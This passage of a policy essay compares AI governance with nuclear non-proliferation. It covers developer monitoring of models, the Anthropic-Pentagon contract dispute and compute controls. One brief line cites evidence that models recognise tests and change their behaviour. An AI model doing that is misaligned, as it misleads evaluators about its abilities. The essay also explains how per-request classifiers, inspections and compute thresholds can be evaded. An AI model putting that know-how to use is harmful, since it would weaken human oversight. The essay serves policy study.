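Herzog, Berke and colleagues, who specialise in nuclear non-proliferation, criticise the Mythos restriction in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (2026). They see it as ad hoc restraint by an industry that has often not limited its own valuable products, and want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide together which abilities need limits. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic itself decided which danger to address, what remedy to use and which partners to include. But a forum would not have made it any easier to tell the model's civilian uses from its coercive ones.

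### What the developer can and cannot see

Each kind of access control gives the developer a different and partial view:

| Control | What it shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | The wording of a request and its answer | What the user does with the answer |
| Stored records | Patterns across an account's requests | Work done with other companies' models |
| Identity check | Who the customer is | What the customer's staff intend |
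| Limited release | Which organisations have access | Who else gets in through them |

A classifier is weakest when the harm comes from many requests combined. If the ministry in the earlier example asked only for the topic and tone of each message, every request would look like customer service, and even a perfect classifier that judged requests one at a time would allow them all. Only someone who reviewed all the account's requests together might notice that the messages came from citizens and that the ratings were about the government.

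This is why developers keep records. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos users' prompts for 30 days to check for misuse. Some customers object because their prompts contain secrets, such as unrepaired flaws in their own software. Anthropic lets eligible security customers with an existing no-storage agreement keep it for Mythos 5.2. It is also preparing a system that would monitor records automatically while they stay on the customer's own computers. Vaynman and Volpe's trade-off between detection and secrecy thus also arises in ordinary commercial contracts, where the customers with the most sensitive work are again the hardest to monitor.

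State customers pose a different problem, because a police force or defence ministry passes identity checks easily and its coercive work is usually lawful. Developers also adapt models for such customers. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The change makes sense, since intelligence analysts have to read about weapons and attacks, but it weakens one of the few automatic checks on what their employers do. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer may see little or nothing of how people use it and has to rely on the terms of its contract.

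Governments can also decide who else gets access. Soon after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Access controls can effectively keep out criminals and foreign states, but not the state with authority over the developer.

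### Open-weight models

All of these controls require users to reach the model through the developer's computers, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Of the measures in this section, only those that change the knowledge stored in the weights still work after publication, and they work only for narrow areas of knowledge.

Some writers think restricting open-weight models would do more harm than good. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For most of the others, downloading a model is the main way to use advanced AI without sending data abroad. Gomes argues that if governments restrict such models without offering an alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers, where nobody can audit their use.

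The argument about dependence is strong. The evidence that risk moves elsewhere is weaker, because it is mainly about chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden chatbots at work. Neither shows that dangerous uses would be as common under restriction as under open release. Gomes has better support for the claim that no single country can stop the spread of models that others publish.

The value of a limited release therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Using studies from 2024, O'Brien and colleagues estimate the gap at six to twelve months, close to the AI Security Institute's estimate of six to ten months for cyber skills. If the institute's figure applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and February 2027, or later if such a large jump proves harder to match. In June, Anthropic expected that many other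 companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

Even a delay of that length helps computer security, because the partners can use it to repair their software. They now find flaws faster than anyone can check and fix them, so a longer delay would help more. People whose messages a ministry wants to sort have no comparable way to use a delay to protect themselves from surveillance and censorship. The ministry also doesn't need to wait, since open-weight models that are already available can rate the tone of a message.

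## Contract limits on state use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a state runs a model on a classified network, the developer must rely mainly on the contract to limit how the state uses the model. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that allowed most military uses and excluded two. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove both exclusions. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security under two laws, and two courts have since reached opposite results.

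### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

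Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude, by itself, identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon.

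Anthropic was trying to exclude two coercive uses while accepting many others, so its exclusions did not separate civilian from coercive uses. Officers could use Claude to help find targets in Iran, as long as a person ordered the strike, and the ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on how the department can use the AI.

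Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording from December to March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage what they sell. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

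Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude. The war with Iran began on 28 February, while the military was still using Claude.

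Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, but they never signed one.

### Each side's case

The Pentagon argues, on practical grounds, that a commander has to know a tool will work. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case in the record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that the company had acted in bad faith. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. No officer would want to depend on reaching a company by phone during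 an attack. The government's lawyer also told the court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The other argument is about authority, since Congress and the president answer to voters, unlike Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about how it would use it.

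Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons rested mainly on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. Its case against mass surveillance rested on rights. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. Because AI reduces the staff needed to sift such records, a contract term allowing "any lawful use" permits more surveillance as models improve, even if Congress doesn't change the law.

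The argument from authority is strong, because few people would want a company's executives to decide how a democracy defends itself. But it supports switching suppliers more than punishing the company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. As models improve, Anthropic's argument about surveillance will get stronger, but its argument about reliability will weaken, and the Pentagon can test reliability itself.

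### Two laws and two rulings

The two designations rest on similar laws with an important difference in wording:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
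| Result | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The judges upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic challenged both designations in March. Lin suspended the first on 26 March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with the company. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchasing in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

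In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition. Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She added that the government's conduct did not suggest it feared sabotage. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

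The evidence about how the military runs Claude especially hurt the government's case. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The installed copy does not change, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

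The government then changed its argument, saying that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy views into a future version. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. That difficulty is real, but it applies to every developer's models and has little to do with the contract. Lin noted that, on this theory, Anthropic could have accepted every term the Pentagon wanted and still been a risk.

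The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took a different view under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises their reasoning. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, so the government does not have to show a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.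 They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in section 4713 as meaning something deceptive, like the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the law would not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions it has announced. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

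The majority's reading has support in the text, since Congress wrote "adversary" into one law and left it out of the other. But it is broad enough that the Pentagon could apply it to any large developer, since they all train their models to decline some requests. The majority also treated contract clauses and trained refusals as parts of one problem, although only a trained refusal can make an installed model stop working, and it would remain in the model after Anthropic gave up the clause. The majority had a stronger argument that the Pentagon could not be sure how future versions would behave, and courts usually defer to the military on that kind of judgment.

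On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in effect. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

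Even if Anthropic wins all its lawsuits, it will not get its two exclusions back. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not require it to use Claude. The lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a company for insisting on such terms, and no court has suggested that a company can impose them on a government that would rather buy elsewhere.

### What rival suppliers accepted

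OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. According to extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok model on classified systems.

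OpenAI's exclusions resemble Anthropic's on paper, but the one on weapons depends on rules that the Pentagon can change. If the Pentagon rewrote its policy to require less human control, the contract would allow weapons uses that it now excludes. OpenAI argued that it had better protection in practice, because it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and have security-cleared staff involved. Amodei called this "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, which Lin's order quotes. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. Still, outsiders cannot check how well the filters work on classified tasks, or whether OpenAI would use them to block something that the Pentagon considered lawful.

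The episode also shows why it is hard for one supplier to refuse terms that others accept. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. A competitor that accepted the Pentagon's terms avoided those risks and gained a contract.

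### Who can see a breach, and who can act on it

Enforcing a limit on use requires someone who can see when the customer breaks it. Lin described Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as "purely contractual". The company cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, Anthropic cannot read the scores, and only the customer has the records.

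Anthropic therefore had to learn about its model's use from other people. According to media reports in the court record, the company raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor whose software included Claude, about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But Michael's memo listed the questioning as one reason Anthropic had become a threat, even though asking was the only way the company could check whether its terms were being followed.

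If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but it could not have switched off the copy the military already had. Refusing upgrades gives a developer some leverage, since a model that was among the best in January may be well behind by the end of the year. But falling behind takes months to matter, and a customer with other suppliers can avoid it.

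Replacing Claude took time. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it, and Michael had complained about the work of connecting other models to classified systems. Because the government had legal power over Anthropic, its dependence on Claude became a reason to threaten compulsion. In an ordinary market, that dependence would have strengthened Anthropic's position.

### The comparison with nuclear suppliers

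Anthropic's terms most resemble India's promise to Canada about the CIRUS reactor, which gave Canada no right to inspect. Canada still found out how India had used the reactor, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. But if the government used a classified network to breach the surveillance ban, people outside the government might never find out.

Nuclear suppliers now have stronger means of enforcing their conditions than AI companies do. They can rely on IAEA inspections instead of the customer's word or chance remarks from a contractor. A power reactor also needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier has regular opportunities to stop deliveries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's common rules make it harder for a customer to play one supplier off against another. AI companies had no such common rules when the Pentagon began asking them to drop their limits.

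Nuclear suppliers' conditions can bind even the American government, which keeps uranium from foreign enrichment companies out of its tritium production. The restriction works because accountants can track which uranium is covered by which conditions, and because the sellers are outside American jurisdiction. The government has responded as it did to Anthropic, by seeking a source that sets no conditions. Replacing the uranium requires a new enrichment plant, which takes years to build, while the Pentagon had a deal to replace Claude on the day it banned the model.

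## Computing power as the countable input to AI

Nobody can track a model's weights the way accountants track uranium from plant to plant. But training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which have serial numbers and sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" therefore treat compute as the counterpart of fissile material.

### How much hardware a leading model needs

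Developers measure training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

because each token costs about two operations per weight for the prediction and four more for working out the adjustment. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, though in practice it achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 of them would need about 96 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. The chips would cost $900 million at around $30,000 each, and with their cooling they would draw about 40 megawatts continuously. A company can hide the purpose of such a site much more easily than the site itself.

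Few companies can supply AI hardware. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. For example, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. By this measure, AI hardware should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. However, few organisations own highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, whereas thousands of companies and universities own AI chips and use them every day for ordinary work.

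### From the chip factory to the training run

The simplest control is an export licence. A government sets a performance limit, and a company that wants to sell faster chips abroad has to get permission and say who will receive them. The licence covers the sale, but the buyer may still resell the chips or rent them out.

A chip registry would track AI chips after they are sold. Each chip would get an identity at the factory, and its owners would report every transfer until it was scrapped. Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and smugglers have removed 1,000. By the formula nuclear inspectors use to set sample sizes, checking 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

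Some of these checks could happen remotely. A server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

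Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing, so a further rule would require developers to declare any training run above a set number of operations. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already record chip-hours and network traffic for billing. In one set of tests, software used data such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. But the users in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who are.

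The most ambitious step is to use the hardware itself to verify its workload. In one design, each chip regularly records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is training. The developer later hands over the training data and code for a stretch of the run, and inspectors repeat that stretch to check whether the resulting weights match the next fingerprint. If they don't, the developer trained something other than what it declared. Other designs count a chip's operations and stop the chip when its licence runs out.

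*Hardware-Level Governance* finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, and the few companies that now dominate the supply may no longer do so.

### The rules in force at the end of 2026

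Governments have so far adopted the simpler controls:

| Rule | What it counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | In force since January 2026 |
| US reporting order of 2023 | Large training runs and computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US chip licences for China | Performance of each chip | In force, with exceptions case by case |
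| US remote access rule | Total performance of the chips serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Location of exported chips | Bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales of the newest chips to China | Bill |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law also requires incident reports, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes as the first such duty for developers of leading models. The EU relies on developers' own figures for training compute and has no independent technical means of checking them.

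American chip controls began in 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed them for chips similar to Nvidia's H200, which the US may now license for China case by case. Eligible chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

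Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives such companies a "significant volume" of computing. Most advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant volume as 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centres. That is about 760 H200s, which would take roughly ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore restricts smaller training runs and the running of models, as well as the largest training runs.

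The same rule removed an export category for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created the category in the last days of the Biden administration, but the government never enforced it. Officials can still use export controls against a particular model, as they did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They lifted those controls within three weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

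Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his support as the last approval the measures needed to join the bill. One measure would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.

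The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as location signals or inspections. The American chip industry's association called the tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but his account is plausible because the location method described above needs no new chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out a more practical flaw, which is that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner might know when to move chips back into place.

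These American measures resemble the nuclear suppliers' trigger list, but they lack the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of access to peaceful nuclear technology for safeguards. Belfield proposes adding a similar exchange, in which only countries that let an international agency certify how they regulate AI would receive advanced chips. China currently has no such offer. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

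### Daley's declaration rule

Daley considers what the United States and China would need to do to monitor each other. In his reference case, both agree not to carry out any training run above a set number of operations on the chips the agreement covers without declaring it in advance. Laboratories and data centres keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body compares selected records with chip inventories. If it finds a discrepancy, it can ask for a limited inspection.

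The agreement would give each side warning of what the other is training, without capping that training. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

Even if both joined, Daley expects detection and disclosure to affect each other. Suppose China reports its total chip use every week. American analysts could combine the reports with satellite images and electricity data to work out when Chinese laboratories train models and how often their chips fail. China might respond by reporting less. The United States would then be less sure that no hidden training run was under way and would ask for more access, which would increase China's fear of spying. Better analytical software could make China agree to even less, since each report would reveal more.

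Domestic politics can drive the same cycle. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and no measurement could settle how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite every imaginable way to evade it as proof that nobody can verify it.

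His main remedy is to design monitoring that shows whether a country is complying, reveals as little else as possible, and lets that country check what others have learned. Researchers have tried to minimise disclosure in six small verification tasks, but not against a hostile state. The feedback is a prediction, since no such agreement exists to test it, but it is plausible. Iran already refuses inspections partly because it fears that the results would help others choose targets.

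Timing is also a problem. Daley writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The run in the earlier example took 96 days on 30,000 chips, so a monthly check would leave time to react. On 300,000 chips, the same run would take less than ten days. As data centres grow, the AI equivalent of breakout time gets shorter for any fixed threshold, so monitoring would have to be almost continuous.

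### The "intangible software" objection

Afina and Lewis think nuclear-style controls cannot work for AI because it is "essentially software-based and general-purpose". A bomb needs special materials, so withholding them physically prevents a country from building one. Afina and Lewis argue that AI is difficult or impossible to contain because it is intangible, especially as more developers publish their models.

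Belfield replies that training a leading model is physical, scarce and expensive. Afina and Lewis accept that training can need heavy investment and supercomputers, so the disagreement is mostly about which stage matters. Belfield is right about the period before and during training, because a developer without the chips cannot produce the weights. The objection becomes much stronger once training ends. At one byte per weight, the model in the earlier example is a 500-gigabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about seven minutes.

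IAEA accounting relies on stolen uranium leaving a shortfall, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. The company may notice the intrusion, but recovering one copy does not make the model secret again. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

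Running a stolen or published model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. Compute controls are therefore most useful before a model exists. They can delay a country's first powerful model, but a single leak or open release could undo much of that delay.

### How a compute threshold drifts

The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below the EU threshold.

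A threefold yearly gain is close to the best-known estimate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain a year. The plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so after two years the same ability might take anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 operations. The estimate also predates much of the recent progress in training models to reason, so the current rate could be quite different.

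*Hardware-Level Governance* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, which means a sixteenfold increase in two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. A regulator should raise the threshold over time if it wants to cover only the leading developers, but lower it if it wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

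Uranium thresholds do not drift in this way. Better centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper, but the amount of 90% uranium that can sustain an explosion is the same as in 1945. Because the material has not changed, the dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is about where governments should have set the enrichment threshold.

Developers can also gain ability without crossing a training threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance* lists four ways:

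- They can fine-tune an existing model, using little compute of their own.
- They can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation.
- They can train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.
- They can spend more compute when the model is in use.

The last, using more computing when the model runs, is hardest to fit into a rule about training, because the weights never change. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or try it many times and keep the best result. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's smaller simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. More attempts need more chips, so limits on total computing still restrain this, but a limit on training does not.

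Regulators can revise their thresholds, and the EU's executive can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the number whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The threshold would then depend on measuring ability, which compute was supposed to stand in for.

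### Measuring isotopes and measuring ability

An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as good a physicist as the people who run the plant. By contrast, Rost argues that checking what an AI system can do requires an evaluator of ability comparable to the system's. Rost adds that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

The first claim is too broad. When a task has a clear result, an evaluator needs much less skill to recognise success than to achieve it. A weak chess player can see who won a game, and the AI Security Institute could tell that a model had broken into its network. Comparable ability matters more when the evaluator has to judge a subtle plan or think of the tests that would expose a skill.

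The second claim holds up better. A model may fail a test because the evaluator phrased the task badly or allowed too little computing time. Rost also cites evidence that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. Uranium enriched to 4% gives the same reading regardless of who inspects it or why. Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that a country has no hidden plant, but they can establish that a sealed container of reactor fuel is not bomb material, which is more assurance than any test gives about a model.

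### What the count leaves out

Even a perfect count of operations would measure the size of a computation but not its purpose. Training a model for hospitals can take the same chips, time and electricity as training one for an intelligence agency. A declaration under Daley's rule could therefore be accurate without showing what the model was for.

The November export rule is meant to separate uses by exempting "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products and posts people see in online shops and on social media. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that run them can do other work, so the computing supplier has to know what the customer uses them for. Like a contract, the exemption depends on customer checks and honest records. A system that ranks posts to keep people reading could also rank criticism of a government lower.

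Much coercive use needs too little compute to exceed any threshold. The ministry that sorts 100,000 messages a day could use a model with 30 billion weights, which performs about 60 billion operations for each token it processes. A message and its instruction total 250 tokens and so require 1.5 × 10^13 operations. One H100 could process the whole day's messages in about an hour. For 50 million messages a day, the ministry would need 22 chips. Even if its system were ten times less efficient, it would need 220, well below the 760 or so that trigger the American licence rule. The ministry could buy a few servers and download an open-weight model, so it would not need to start a training run.

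Larger uses, such as analysing live video from every camera in a country or running thousands of hacking agents at once, need many chips, so a government that cannot get them will do less of both. Compute controls can therefore limit who trains the most powerful models and how much work anyone can do with them, but not what an owner with enough chips does with a model. The controls also place the least restraint on the governments that control the supply of chips.

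## What inseparable uses mean for containing power gained from AI

Filters, contracts and chip counts can each stop some coercive uses of AI. None of them lets outsiders permit a model's civilian uses while reliably preventing its owner from using it to coerce. The consequences for political power follow in four steps:

1. One model serves both civilian and coercive uses.
2. Whoever leads in civilian AI can therefore turn it to coercion at short notice, so the lead brings coercive latency.
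3. Outsiders cannot check a promise of "peaceful use only" in the way that the IAEA checks the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
4. Sharing the benefits of a model also shares its power, so the NPT's exchange of civilian technology for a promise not to build weapons would not work for AI.

A society that accepted all four claims would have to either limit AI for everyone or govern how people use it and who controls it.

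### How well the steps hold

The claim that civilian and coercive uses share a model is weaker for biological weapons and for specialised systems such as missile guidance. Neither exception matters much for government surveillance or policing, so the first step of the argument mostly holds.

A lead in civilian AI does not bring coercive power by itself, because the companies with the best models have no police or soldiers. Most governments have both but lack a leading model. Latent coercive power therefore lies mainly with the few states that can buy from a leading developer or put pressure on one. Gomes cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Cyberattacks are an exception because they don't require police or soldiers, and a developer could carry one out with little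 more than its own model and chips.

The value of a lead in AI depends on whom a state wants to coerce. An old open-weight model may be good enough for a ministry that watches its own citizens, because it isn't competing with anyone who has a better model. Against a rival state with similar technology, the size of the lead matters. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the strategic value of AI is continuous, so a slightly better model brings a slight advantage, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. On this view, every government gains some latent capacity to coerce people at home as models spread, and the leader gains extra capacity abroad only while it stays ahead.

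In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn acknowledged that superintelligence might give its maker a lasting advantage, but they called it an unproven concept. That possibility is harder to dismiss now, because in the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

Promises about how AI is used are harder to check than promises under the NPT, but the difference is smaller than it looks. IAEA inspectors check where uranium is, but they can learn little from that about a government's intentions, and Iran built up its stock of 60% enriched uranium under inspection. Still, a country that wants to make a bomb from declared uranium has to move or further enrich material that inspectors have counted, while the owner of an AI model only has to change an instruction. Suppose a state let inspectors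 read every request to its models in one data centre. They would see any coercive use there, along with many secrets, but the state could run a second copy of the weights on a few servers elsewhere without anything going missing from the first data centre. A promise not to train models above a certain size is easier to check, which is one reason so many proposals regulate size instead of purpose.

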